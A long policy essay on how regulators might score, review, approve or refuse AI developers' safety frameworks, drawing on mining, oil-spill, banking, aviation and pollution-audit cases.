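OpenAI came second overall with 33 per cent, and Cohere came last with 8 per cent. The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best clause any of the twelve had written for each criterion. That score is three times the median, so a reviewer can often ask for a stronger clause that another developer has already published. This works best for governance, where companies can also borrow practices from banks and airlines, and less well for risk analysis, where good methods may not exist yet.

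The weakest results were on basic questions. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero for looking for risks they didn't already know about, and none set a limit on acceptable risk that combined the severity and probability of harm. No company scored above 10 per cent for giving a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat the safeguards. For measures against loss of control, the median was 6 per cent.

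These scores rate only documents, so a careful company that writes little down may score poorly. Google DeepMind scored 20 per cent and Meta 21 per cent, but the website AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do outside their frameworks, gave them 20 and 5 per cent. The method also gives credit for having a threshold even if the developer set it far too high. Graders may have an interest in the results too. The researchers disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third. If a regulator used such scores to decide on approval, developers could raise theirs by adding promises that require little of them.

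### What changed when frameworks became binding

The study finished before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so it can't show how California's law affected frameworks. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, had seven experts grade the frameworks again in mid-2026. Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The reviewers found that all five companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. But thresholds still rarely had numbers, and it was often unclear who could stop a release. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had criticised xAI in December 2025 for not specifying what would happen if a model crossed a threshold, and the reviewers made the same criticism in July 2026.

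Anthropic and OpenAI responded to the law by writing a second document. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* leaves legal requirements that go beyond it to "separate documents", and the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California. OpenAI (2026) kept its Preparedness Framework for practices that exceed the law and put the legal requirements in the second document. This lets a developer keep its more ambitious promises in a document that the state may not be able to enforce.

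Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic's compliance framework is much thinner than its voluntary policy, and that it sets out risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. Gallagher writes for a campaign group, but Stelling and colleagues also considered the voluntary policy more comprehensive and scored it for that reason. Anthropic replies that much of the compliance framework reflects practices it has followed for years.

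Giving frameworks legal force seems to have made them cover more topics and made companies more cautious about what they promise. The evidence is thin because it comes from a few companies that were also under growing competitive pressure. xAI changed "would" to "may" in its framework in August 2025, a month before California's governor signed the law.

### Why a precise promise costs more

According to Kodama and Chen, California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework. A precise promise makes a violation easier to prove, as in Braithwaite's accounting example. If the developer promised that no more than 1 per cent of jailbreak attempts would succeed, a test result could be enough to prove a violation.

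Suppose a developer thinks there is a one in five chance that its next model will miss the 1 per cent target. Fixing the model would take a month, and each month of delay costs $50 million in sales.

Release anyway and risk the fine: 0.2 × $1 million = $200,000

Keep the promise and delay: 0.2 × $50 million = $10 million

The expected cost of keeping the promise is fifty times the expected fine, so a company that intends to obey its framework has a much stronger reason to avoid precise targets than one willing to pay the fine. Raising the fine would make companies more likely to keep precise promises but less willing to write them. Getting companies to do both requires a reviewer who can insist on precision or a government minimum that is already precise.

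### The case against early precision

Developers can also reasonably argue for vagueness on the grounds that a precise rule can lock in a bad test. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months. Anthropic (2026) reports that the company once finished three days late because its staff were improving the tests, and that it then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The company also replaced placeholder tests of a model's ability to work alone with ones it considered better, although the policy could be read as forbidding this without a formal update.

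Numbers can also be ambiguous. Anthropic later set a threshold at the point where AI would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers couldn't tell whether this meant doubling the progress of AI itself or doubling the productivity of researchers, and the company had to clarify the threshold.

Attaching a strict consequence to a capability test can also distort the result. Gallagher reports that Karnofsky felt Anthropic's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that they had them could have forced a costly slowdown. He didn't think the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result. The research organisation GovAI concluded in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a company should be honest about its constraints instead of retaining commitments it won't follow.

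These are good reasons to let developers replace tests, but weaker reasons to omit the result a model must achieve. A framework can limit how often safeguards may fail and still let the developer switch to a harder test. Karnofsky's point about pressure is harder to answer, and it suggests that someone other than the developer should decide whether a model has reached a threshold.

### How the EU Code changed between drafts

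Companies can also influence the rules on what a framework must contain. Independent experts wrote the EU Code for the Commission. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text in July 2025. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part.

The second draft of the Code required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third moved it to a list of risks that signatories could consider. The drafters described the third version as more streamlined. There was also a legal argument for the change, because the AI Act ties systemic risk to the abilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler software can discriminate against job applicants. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the act called the narrowing "dangerous" and "undemocratic". The final Code leaves discrimination off its list of four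 compulsory risks but requires developers to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights.

The duty to use outside evaluators also became narrower. The third draft asked developers to get outside assessments of systemic risk, including tests of the model. Kodama and Chen explain that the final Code requires outside evaluators to test the model, but exempts a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. A test can show what a model is able to do, while a risk assessment also covers who might misuse it and whether the safeguards are enough.

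Companies lobbied hard while the experts were drafting the Code. In February 2025 Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said it would impose "unworkable and technically unfeasible requirements", and his counterpart at Google called it a step in the wrong direction. That April, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported that model developers had their own workshops with the drafters. The workshops gave developers better access than most participants had, but this doesn't show that developers caused either change.

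### When a strict plan protects the company

A company can also benefit from a plan that is too strict, as some American drug makers have. The FDA can require the maker of a dangerous drug to run a risk-management programme, for example by selling only through certified pharmacies. The maker usually drafts the programme, and the FDA approves it. A competitor that wants to sell a generic copy needs samples of the original to show that the two work in the same way. Some makers refused to supply them, arguing that their approved programmes restricted sales.

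One of the drugs was thalidomide, which had returned to the American market in 1998 under strict controls to prevent use during pregnancy. In 2014 the generic manufacturer Mylan sued the drug's maker, Celgene, for refusing to sell it samples of thalidomide and a related cancer drug. A 2007 law already barred drugmakers from using such controls to block generic drugs, but it gave competitors no simple way to obtain samples. Congress provided one in December 2019 with the CREATES Act, which lets a generic company sue for samples on commercially reasonable terms. A court can also order a drugmaker that withheld samples without a good reason to pay the generic company.

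An established AI developer could promise to give only "trusted partners" access to a powerful model. The restriction could keep the model away from criminals, but the developer could also use it to turn away an independent evaluator or a start-up with a competing product. A regulator could approve the restriction on condition that the developer grants access on fair terms to anyone who meets published safety requirements.

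A large developer could also promise expensive security that it already has, and then urge the government to require it of everyone. The security might be worth having, but the regulator should check whether smaller companies could achieve the same protection more cheaply.

### Rewriting a vague clause

OpenAI promises to adjust its safeguards "as appropriate, to mitigate systemic risks to acceptable levels". METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, offers free template language for frameworks, with sections for developers to fill in. For biological and chemical weapons, a developer could replace OpenAI's clause with the following one, whose numbers are all invented.

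> Before giving a model to more than 50 employees or to anyone outside the company, we will test whether it could help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon. If we cannot rule this out, an outside team will have 20 business days to try to defeat the safeguards, using at least 500 requests that the regulator has seen. We will not widen access if more than 5 in any 500 requests produce an answer that two of three specialists consider useful for making a weapon. No executive may waive this limit, and a competitor's release does not change it. We may replace the requests with harder ones if we give the regulator our reasons.

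A reviewer can calculate how well this clause would work. If the safeguards fail on 0.5 per cent of such requests, the model will pass about 96 per cent of the time. The chance of passing falls to about 62 per cent if they fail on 1 per cent of requests, and to about 7 per cent if they fail on 2 per cent. A regulator that considers a 1 per cent failure rate too dangerous could lower the limit from 5 answers to 2, which would cut the chance of passing at that rate to about 12 per cent.

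A developer could also choose 500 requests that its safeguards already block, so the regulator would need someone expert enough to recognise an easy test.

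## Reviewing a plan and refusing approval

Spotting an easy test does little good unless the regulator can check the developer's results and refuse the framework if they don't hold up.

### The steps of a review

Suppose a framework promises that no more than 1 per cent of requests for help with a biological weapon will get a useful answer. A careful review could go through six steps.

1. An official checks that the framework covers every required risk and that the developer has attached its test results. If anything is missing, the official returns the draft before a specialist spends time on it.
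2. Specialists assess whether the tests are hard enough. They notice that each test puts its whole question in one message, while a real attacker might spread the question over several conversations.
3. The regulator runs its own test, including spread-out questions, and gets a useful answer 4 per cent of the time.
4. The regulator asks the developer to explain the difference. The developer shows that a quarter of those answers contained errors that made them useless, so the figure falls to 3 per cent.
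5. The specialists write down what they tested, which of the developer's arguments they accepted, and why.
6. A senior official who took no part in the testing reads their reasons and decides. If the official refuses the framework, the letter states what the developer must change.

The regulator should do its own calculation before it questions the developer, or the developer's explanation may influence what it tests.

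Written reasons matter most for approvals. A developer that is refused will demand an explanation and may go to court, but people may not ask why an official approved a framework until something goes wrong. The FRONTIER Act would require written reasons when the government halts a model. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a final emergency order would have to state the facts behind it, the conditions for lifting it, and any corrective action that could remove the danger. A law that required developers to get their frameworks approved could also require officials to give equally detailed reasons for accepting one.

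### What standard a framework must meet

The decision also depends on the standard. Suppose other developers' safeguards fail on 4 per cent of these requests, and the government allows 1 per cent. With a figure of 3 per cent, the regulator would approve the plan if it compared the developer with others, but refuse it if it applied the government's limit.

| Standard | What the reviewer asks | Decision |
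|---|---|---|
| Required headings | Does the framework have a section on biological weapons? | Approve |
| Industry practice | Is the developer at least as careful as its competitors? | Approve |
| Fixed minimum | Do the safeguards fail on no more than 1 per cent of requests? | Refuse |
| Benefits outweigh risk | Are the model's expected benefits greater than its expected harm? | Depends on both estimates |

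Checking that a plan covers each required heading is quick, and two officials will usually reach the same answer. This works well as the first step of a review but is not enough on its own, because a developer can pass by writing something under each heading.

Industry practice improves as developers find better methods, and a developer can't easily argue that a measure is impossible if its competitors already use it. But practice may be weak across the whole industry. All twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored were weak on measurable safeguards against misuse, so comparing them with one another would have shown little. Under ARI's proposal, the government would consider industry practice when setting its minimum but could require more.

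A fixed minimum makes refusal easier to defend, because the developer can see which number its plan missed. The minimum is less effective if officials can easily waive it. American mining rules set criteria for roof control plans, such as the distance between roof bolts, but a district manager can approve a plan that doesn't meet them if the roof will still hold. The rules don't specify how the manager should determine whether it will.

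A government can also stop releases without publishing any standard. ARI writes that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Developers can't prepare for such a review, and outsiders can't tell whether officials stopped a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

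Under the FRONTIER Act's benefits test, verifiers would have to consider the probability and size of both the benefits and the catastrophic risks. The bill doesn't give a formula, but one natural reading is:

chance of benefits × value of benefits > chance of catastrophe × cost of catastrophe

Suppose a model has expected benefits of $20 billion and a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes a cost-benefit test.

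Suppose a safeguard costing $100 million would cut the chance of catastrophe to 0.1 per cent. It would reduce expected harm by $9 billion, or ninety times its cost. The verifier would have no basis to demand it under this test, because the model already passes without it. British workplace safety law avoids this problem by requiring employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under a similar duty, the developer would have to pay for the safeguard.

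The result also depends on what the verifier compares the model with. If the developer's previous model already provides $18 billion of the benefits, the new one adds only $2 billion and fails. The bill's definition doesn't specify which comparison to use. The definition also applies to one model at a time. If ten models each carry an independent 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, all ten could pass, but the chance of at least one catastrophe would be almost 10 per cent.

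Estimating the risk is even harder. If experts put the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe between 0.1 and 5 per cent, the expected harm ranges from $1 billion to $50 billion, and the verifier can justify either approving or refusing the plan. The developer will support its estimate of the benefits with sales forecasts and customer studies, which may make the benefits look more certain than they are.

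Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks, but the patients who risk side effects are usually the ones who hope to get better, and clinical trials measure both the benefits and the side effects. With a frontier model, the developer and its customers may receive most of the benefits while other people bear much of the risk.

The test has a serious purpose, since a limit that ignored benefits could block a model that would save many more lives than it endangered. Its importance would depend on the Commerce Department's minimum requirements. If they included firm limits on risk, verifiers could weigh benefits only within those limits. If they merely listed topics, verifiers would decide mostly by comparing benefits and risks.

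### Crandall Canyon

Crandall Canyon was a Utah coal mine where miners worked more than 2,000 feet underground. The operator used retreat mining, in which miners remove the coal pillars that support the roof and let it fall behind them as they withdraw. At that depth a pillar can burst under the load, an event miners call a bump. On 6 August 2007 pillars failed and threw coal across a half-mile area, killing six miners. Another burst ten days later killed three rescuers, including a federal inspector.

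The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) had approved the plan for removing pillars in that part of the mine less than two months earlier. A Senate committee asked the Labor Department's inspector general to examine the approval, and the resulting audit, *MSHA Could Not Show It Made the Right Decision* (2008), concluded that MSHA had been negligent.

MSHA had come close to finding a serious problem. The operator's consultants had used computer models from NIOSH, a federal research institute, to calculate whether the pillars would hold. In 2006 a first-year MSHA engineer ran a NIOSH model and found inconsistencies in the operator's proposal. The district manager wrote to the operator in November asking for an explanation. MSHA's roof control supervisor later said that his staff had met the operator and settled the differences in favour of the consultants' figures. Nobody recorded the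 reasons, but the supervisor, writing from memory after the collapse, listed the strength of the coal as one of the disputed points.

In an invented example, a pillar must support a load of 100, and the standard coal strength gives it a capacity of 90, so the model predicts that it will fail. Assuming that the coal is a third stronger raises the capacity to 120, and the same pillar appears safe. After the accident, NIOSH found that the consultants had used a higher strength than its standard value, and called their analysis "very unconservative". MSHA's *Crandall Canyon Accident Investigation* later blamed the collapse on an inadequate mine design resulting from the consultants' flawed analysis.

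MSHA had another warning in March 2007, when a bump in the northern part of the mine forced the operator to stop work there. An MSHA inspector visited that month but didn't look at the damaged area, because the operator planned to seal it. He marked the roof control plan "Adequate" on the review form. On 15 May MSHA received a consultants' report that described "heavy damage" from the bump. The next day the operator applied to remove pillars in the southern part, and MSHA approved the plan on 15 June without inspecting the damage in the north.

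Officials also had other sources of information they didn't use. Local mine inspectors told the auditors that nobody had consulted them about the plan, although the supervisor said he had asked the field office. A federal land inspector had recorded concerns about the pillars, but his agency had no arrangement for sharing reports with MSHA. The district manager didn't ask MSHA's own technical centre for help, and said he doubted it would have reached a different answer.

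The supervisor required the operator to make one change, which was to leave more pillars standing near an air passage. The consultants had advised against skipping pillars, but he assumed the change would make the mine more stable and didn't run the model again. Reviewers who rewrite part of a plan need to check their own changes as carefully as the firm's.

Better procedures might have caught some of this. MSHA headquarters required each district to include twenty controls in its review procedure, and this district had left out twelve. None of the country's eleven coal districts had included all twenty. This district had a technical checklist, but its staff said they rarely, if ever, used it to review plans.

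MSHA accepted all the audit's recommendations but objected to the word "negligent". It maintained that its specialists had visited the northern section and required changes before approving pillar removal there. The auditors didn't try to determine whether a better review would have prevented the deaths. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Roof Control Plan Review & Monitoring* (2013) examined plan reviews again. MSHA replied that it had made measurable improvements since the accident and that the draft of this audit gave an incomplete account of them.

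### BP's spill plan

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico that lasted almost three months. The year before, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated offshore drilling, had approved BP's 582-page *Regional Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009) for the Gulf.

The plan listed walruses, sea otters and sea lions among the Gulf's sensitive wildlife, although none of them live there. The wildlife experts it named included a professor who had died in 2005. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *BP's gulf oil spill response plan lists the walrus*, several telephone numbers in the plan were wrong or out of service. Mother Jones (2010) reported that one web address belonged to a Japanese shopping site.

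These mistakes probably did little to worsen the spill, but a reader with no knowledge of drilling could have caught them. Much more seriously, the plan contained nothing on how to cope with a deepwater blowout, as the campaign group PEER pointed out in *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?* Staff of the presidential commission on the spill found that BP's only tested way to stop one was drilling a relief well, which is slow, according to Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010).

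MMS guidance divided these plans into numbered sections. Officials may have approved BP's plan after checking only that the company had filled in each section, or they may have read the text and missed the errors.

Comparing plans would have helped. At a House hearing in June 2010, Representative Ed Markey pointed out that four other oil companies had nearly identical plans, three of which also mentioned walruses. A reviewer who saw Arctic animals in several Gulf plans should have wondered whether the plans were written for the Gulf. AI developers can now produce hundreds of pages of plausible text in minutes, so a regulator can infer even less about the work behind a framework from its length.

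### The banks that had to try again

On 13 April 2016 the US Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, refused the resolution plans of Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. The law let the agencies refuse a plan that was "not credible" or would not allow an orderly bankruptcy. They gave the banks until 1 October to correct the problems (Federal Reserve and FDIC, *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans*, 2016).

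The Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Resolution Plan Assessment Framework and Firm Determinations* (2016) explains that each agency had organised its staff in two ways. Some teams read everything from one bank, while others compared how all the banks handled one subject. A team comparing banks would be well placed to notice text copied from one plan to another. Among other things, the agencies checked whether a failing bank would have enough cash in the right subsidiaries and whether its board would know when to file for bankruptcy.

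The Federal Reserve and the FDIC separated deficiencies, which a bank had to fix by October, from shortcomings, which could wait until its next full plan in July 2017. Both agencies had to agree that a problem was a deficiency. Only the FDIC rejected Goldman Sachs's plan, and only the Federal Reserve rejected Morgan Stanley's, so both banks had until 2017. Requiring agreement protects a firm from one unreasonable regulator, but it also lets one timid or captured regulator prevent a refusal.

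Four of the five banks corrected the deficiencies in their resolution plans, but Wells Fargo corrected only one of its three. In December 2016 the FDIC and the Federal Reserve barred it from setting up international bank entities or buying any non-bank subsidiary, according to their *Agencies Announce Determinations on October Resolution Plan Submissions* (2016). If its next attempt in March 2017 also failed, they would limit the size of its non-bank business. If the deficiencies remained after two years, they could order it to sell parts of the company. Wells Fargo's revised plan passed, and the agencies lifted the restrictions in April 2017.

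Refusing approval was workable mainly because the banks stayed open. Customers could still use their accounts while Wells Fargo lost opportunities to expand, so the penalty fell mostly on the company. The regulators could therefore threaten refusal credibly, whereas Congress had been unwilling to let a ban stop the railways. The regulators also sent each bank a letter listing its deficiencies and the required corrections, which left less room to argue about what they wanted. They already supervised these banks closely and could compare eight plans filed at the same time.

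An AI regulator could refuse a framework in a similar way. The developer could keep offering its existing models, but could not release a more capable one or expand its internal use until it had corrected the stated deficiencies. The regulator could add restrictions if the developer missed the deadline. It would also need the power to restrict an existing model if that model were the source of the danger.

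The banking reviews were slow by AI standards. The banks had filed their plans in July 2015, nine months before the refusals, and an AI developer might release several models in that time. Regulators also couldn't be sure that an approved plan would work, because only a bank's failure would test it fully.

### How capture affects a review

Regulatory capture can happen without bribery, because a reviewer who depends on the firm's data may accept its conclusions rather than spend months checking them. MSHA had its own model to run at Crandall Canyon but still accepted the consultants' figures. An AI regulator would be more dependent if the developer chose which test results to disclose and limited officials' access to the AI model.

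Reviewers can also come to share the industry's outlook. The roof control supervisor judged the Crandall Canyon plan partly by the past success of retreat mining, and that approach probably seemed reasonable to everyone he worked with. Reviewers who used to work at AI companies may likewise trust a test because they used it for years. A regulator could reduce this risk by asking someone from another field, such as biosecurity or aviation safety, to argue against approval.

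The prospect of a job at a regulated company gives officials a more direct reason to be lenient. In May 2010 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that an MMS inspector had inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with the company. Few people can evaluate frontier models, and many of them have worked for a developer or may want to. A ban on joining a developer soon after leaving government would reduce the conflict of interest, but it would also put off some of the best applicants.

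Pressure can come from the firm or from politicians. A Crandall Canyon official emailed the supervisor on 13 and 14 June 2007 to ask about the southern plan and offer help. MSHA approved the plan the next day. The plan had already been under review for a month, and firms often ask when they will get a decision, so the timing is only weak evidence of pressure. Politicians have more power over officials than firms do. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary for AI Security, who would oversee most of the system. The Secretary would have to consult this official about emergency orders but could ignore the advice.

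The best-known research on capture in AI policy is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, for which Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 policy experts. Companies' influence over which issues policymakers discuss came up in 15 of the interviews, advocacy such as lobbying in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in 9. The experts worried most that capture would lead to weak regulation or none.

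The interviews suggest where to look, but they record experts' beliefs and can't measure how often companies succeed. They also concern policymaking more than the review of a particular company's plan. An expert may attribute weak regulation to lobbying when officials just lacked time or disagreed about the risk.

Capture and understaffing are hard to tell apart because an overworked reviewer will usually accept the firm's figures, just as a captured one would. Comparing reviews of different firms can help. If reviewers question small developers closely but approve a well-connected one on similar evidence, a shortage of staff doesn't explain the difference. A regulator could also give a second team more time to review a sample of approved frameworks. If the second team finds serious errors that the first would have corrected with more time, the problem is probably a lack of resources. Capture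 becomes more likely if the first team knew about the errors and approved the framework anyway.

The Crandall Canyon auditors tried to compare MSHA's treatment of Murray Energy, the mine's co-owner, with its treatment of other companies, but MSHA had kept too little documentation for any of the plans they examined. MSHA cited more than $420,000 in penalties against another Murray mine as evidence that it hadn't favoured the company, but a regulator can be strict in inspections and lenient in plan reviews. The approval of BP's plan looks more like neglect than favouritism, since BP gained nothing from listing walruses. But neglect can also result from capture, if an industry has lobbied to keep its regulator small.

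### How many reviewers an AI regulator needs

Suppose eight developers each file four framework revisions a year, and each revision takes one team six weeks to review.

8 developers × 4 revisions × 6 team-weeks = 192 team-weeks

192 team-weeks ÷ 48 working weeks = 4 full-time teams

If half the revisions fail and need another three weeks each, the total rises to 240 team-weeks, and the regulator would need five teams of six, or 30 specialists. It would need more to avoid a backlog if the revisions arrived together, as they might after one developer's breakthrough, rather than evenly spaced. Officials could save time by using AI models to read drafts and run tests, although the best models come from the developers under review.

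Thirty people is a small number for a government but a large share of those with the right skills. In 2025 the European Commission put its AI Office's staff at more than 125, but that included lawyers, economists and administrators, and the office has other duties under the AI Act. Ordinary American federal salaries are capped just below $200,000 a year, far less than leading developers pay experienced researchers.

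The FRONTIER Act would leave most adequacy reviews to private verifiers, but the Commerce Department would still need experts to judge the verifiers' methods. An earlier draft gave this work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's existing office for testing AI models. That draft authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and let the government pay technical experts above the usual scale. The bill as introduced gives the work to the new Under Secretary and omits both the funding and the higher pay. The department could charge developers fees, but only to cover the cost of handling their disclosure statements.

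The Under Secretary would have the same 180 days to write the minimum requirements, the rules for licensing verifiers and the criteria for deciding which changes are significant. CAISI's experience could help, but the bill doesn't mention CAISI, which lost the prominent AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in mid-2026.

ARI would keep adequacy reviews inside government permanently. It thinks the government can maintain the necessary expertise but may not have enough staff to examine every developer continuously. Reviewing only the frameworks seems manageable if the government can hire the people. In an invented example, 30 specialists at $400,000 a year each, including overheads, would cost $12 million a year. The developer in the earlier example, with sales of $50 million a month from one model, takes in that much in about a week.

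## Using outside auditors and company employees as checkers

Thirty specialists might keep up with developers' frameworks, but they couldn't also watch every developer's day-to-day behaviour. Regulators in this position usually delegate some of the checking, partly to save money. The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent head, according to Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. Regulators also delegate because a company's own engineers can notice problems that a visiting official would miss.

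A regulator that delegates checking relies on people who may depend on the company. How much they depend on it varies with the arrangement.

| | Company employee acting for the regulator | Auditor hired by the firm | Auditor assigned by government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the checker? | The company, sometimes with the regulator's consent | The firm | The regulator, perhaps by lottery |
| Who pays? | The company, through a salary | The firm | The firm, ideally through a fund the regulator runs |
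| Who sees the report? | Company managers, and the regulator if someone passes it on | The firm, and others if the law requires it | The regulator and the firm |
| Who can dismiss the checker? | The company | The firm, by hiring someone else next year | The regulator |

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before airlines can carry passengers in it. For decades it has let manufacturers' engineers do part of this work. The agency used to appoint these engineers itself, and they reported to FAA specialists. Under rules from 2005, which Boeing began using in 2009, the company chose and managed the members of its own certification unit. About 45 FAA employees oversaw the unit, which had about 1,500 members.

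By November 2016, the FAA had delegated approval of 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing's unit, according to a 2020 timeline by the Transportation Department's inspector general. The delegated work included the safety assessment of MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's command.

Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and let it move part of the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. A false reading from one sensor could set it off, as happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

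The House transportation committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a test result that Boeing kept from the FAA. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. The safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency.

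Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The company had a financial reason to make the MAX seem as similar as possible to older 737s, having promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials who set training requirements. A jury later acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud.

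In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39 per cent of employees who did certification work for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent said they worried about the consequences of reporting it. An international panel of aviation authorities also found signs of undue pressure in 2019. These findings show that many checkers thought honesty could hurt their careers, but not that fear led any of them to approve MCAS.

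The inspector general concluded in 2021 that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that Boeing's unit didn't guarantee its members enough independence. The House committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists, who wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables. Keeping a decision in government therefore doesn't guarantee its independence from the company.

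### The defence of delegation, and the 2020 law

Dan Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told senators in March 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the certification work itself. In January 2020, a committee appointed by the transportation secretary called delegation effective, warned against dismantling it, and concluded that certifying the Boeing 737 MAX as a new aircraft would not necessarily have made it safer.

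Defenders of delegation could also point out that American airlines had almost no fatal accidents in the decade before the MAX crashes, while the FAA delegated heavily. This is good evidence that delegation can work, but weaker evidence for letting Boeing choose and manage the checkers, because most airliners flying in those years were certified before Boeing began doing so in 2009.

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Boeing still selects and pays the members of its unit, but the FAA must approve each one. Members can speak directly to FAA specialists, and a supervisor who interferes with their work can face a civil penalty. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information. The FAA can't delegate approval of a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will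 react. This requirement would have covered the assumption that pilots would react within four seconds.

An expert panel that the law created reported on Boeing in February 2024. It found that a reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that decide who goes on furlough.

None of the American AI laws lets a developer's employees approve its framework or models on the state's behalf. The nearest equivalent is the internal team that each company promised under the White House accord, which answers to the company. An AI researcher who thinks a biological weapons test is too easy faces much the same pressures as Boeing's engineers, and the FRONTIER Act would do little to help. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post, points out that the bill lets anyone report a safety incident confidentially to the Commerce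 Department but leaves out the whistleblower protections that were in its sponsors' earlier draft, so an employee could lose their job for reporting one.

### The Gujarat experiment

An outside auditor doesn't report to a manager at the company but may need the company to hire it again. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan measured the effect of this dependence in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Many plants there had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report the results to the regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and negotiated the fee.

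The sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010, and left the others under the old one. The new system had four parts.

1. A lottery assigned each plant its auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
3. Engineers who worked for neither the plant nor the auditor repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements.
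4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. The researchers' own measurements showed that 59 per cent did. So at least 52 of every 100 plants exceeded the limit but were reported as complying. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit.

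Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest change compared with the differences between plants, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly about the plants under the new one, so the difference came largely from the system rather than the auditors' characters.

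The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment without repeat checks might have produced lazy auditors instead of dishonest ones. The plants probably cleaned up because the regulator could respond to an honest report by closing them or cutting off their electricity. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment for its audits.

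Under most current proposals for AI auditing, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and a regulator with few staff relies on the report. The same arrangement caused trouble in the old Gujarat system. AI auditing also lacks some of the conditions that made the new Gujarat system work.

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditing firms. With a dozen AI developers and perhaps four qualified auditors, assigning auditors by lottery would still stop a developer from picking the most lenient one, but every auditor would expect to audit every developer again. Some of the auditors' staff might also hope to work for a developer.

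Repeating a measurement is also harder for AI than for pollution, where a second engineer can put a probe into the same chimney. A second AI auditor might get a different result because the developer has updated the model, or because the auditor is better at drawing out the model's abilities. A regulator would need the developer to keep a copy of the exact version that the first auditor tested, and would still have to decide how large a difference suggests dishonesty. Gujarat also had numerical pollution limits, while many AI frameworks contain promises too vague to measure.

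### Compliance audits for AI developers

The yearly audits that Illinois will require from January 2028 cover only compliance, so even an honest auditor could pass a weak framework. In Gujarat, by contrast, the state set the pollution limits, so an honest auditor could reveal that a plant exceeded them.

The compliance audit in the FRONTIER Act has the same limitation, but the U.S. House text sets detailed rules for the auditor. The developer would hire a third party that has experience using experts in frontier model safety. Neither party could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee couldn't depend on the findings. The audit report would have to describe any material departures from the framework, assess the developer's internal controls, and disclose the conflicts of interest of everyone who worked on the audit.

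These rules would stop an auditor from owning the developer's shares or earning a bonus for a favourable report. But an auditor could still get 80 per cent of its income from one developer, because the audit clause doesn't limit a client's share of revenue. The clause also has no rule on changing auditors, so a developer that disliked a report could hire someone else the following year.

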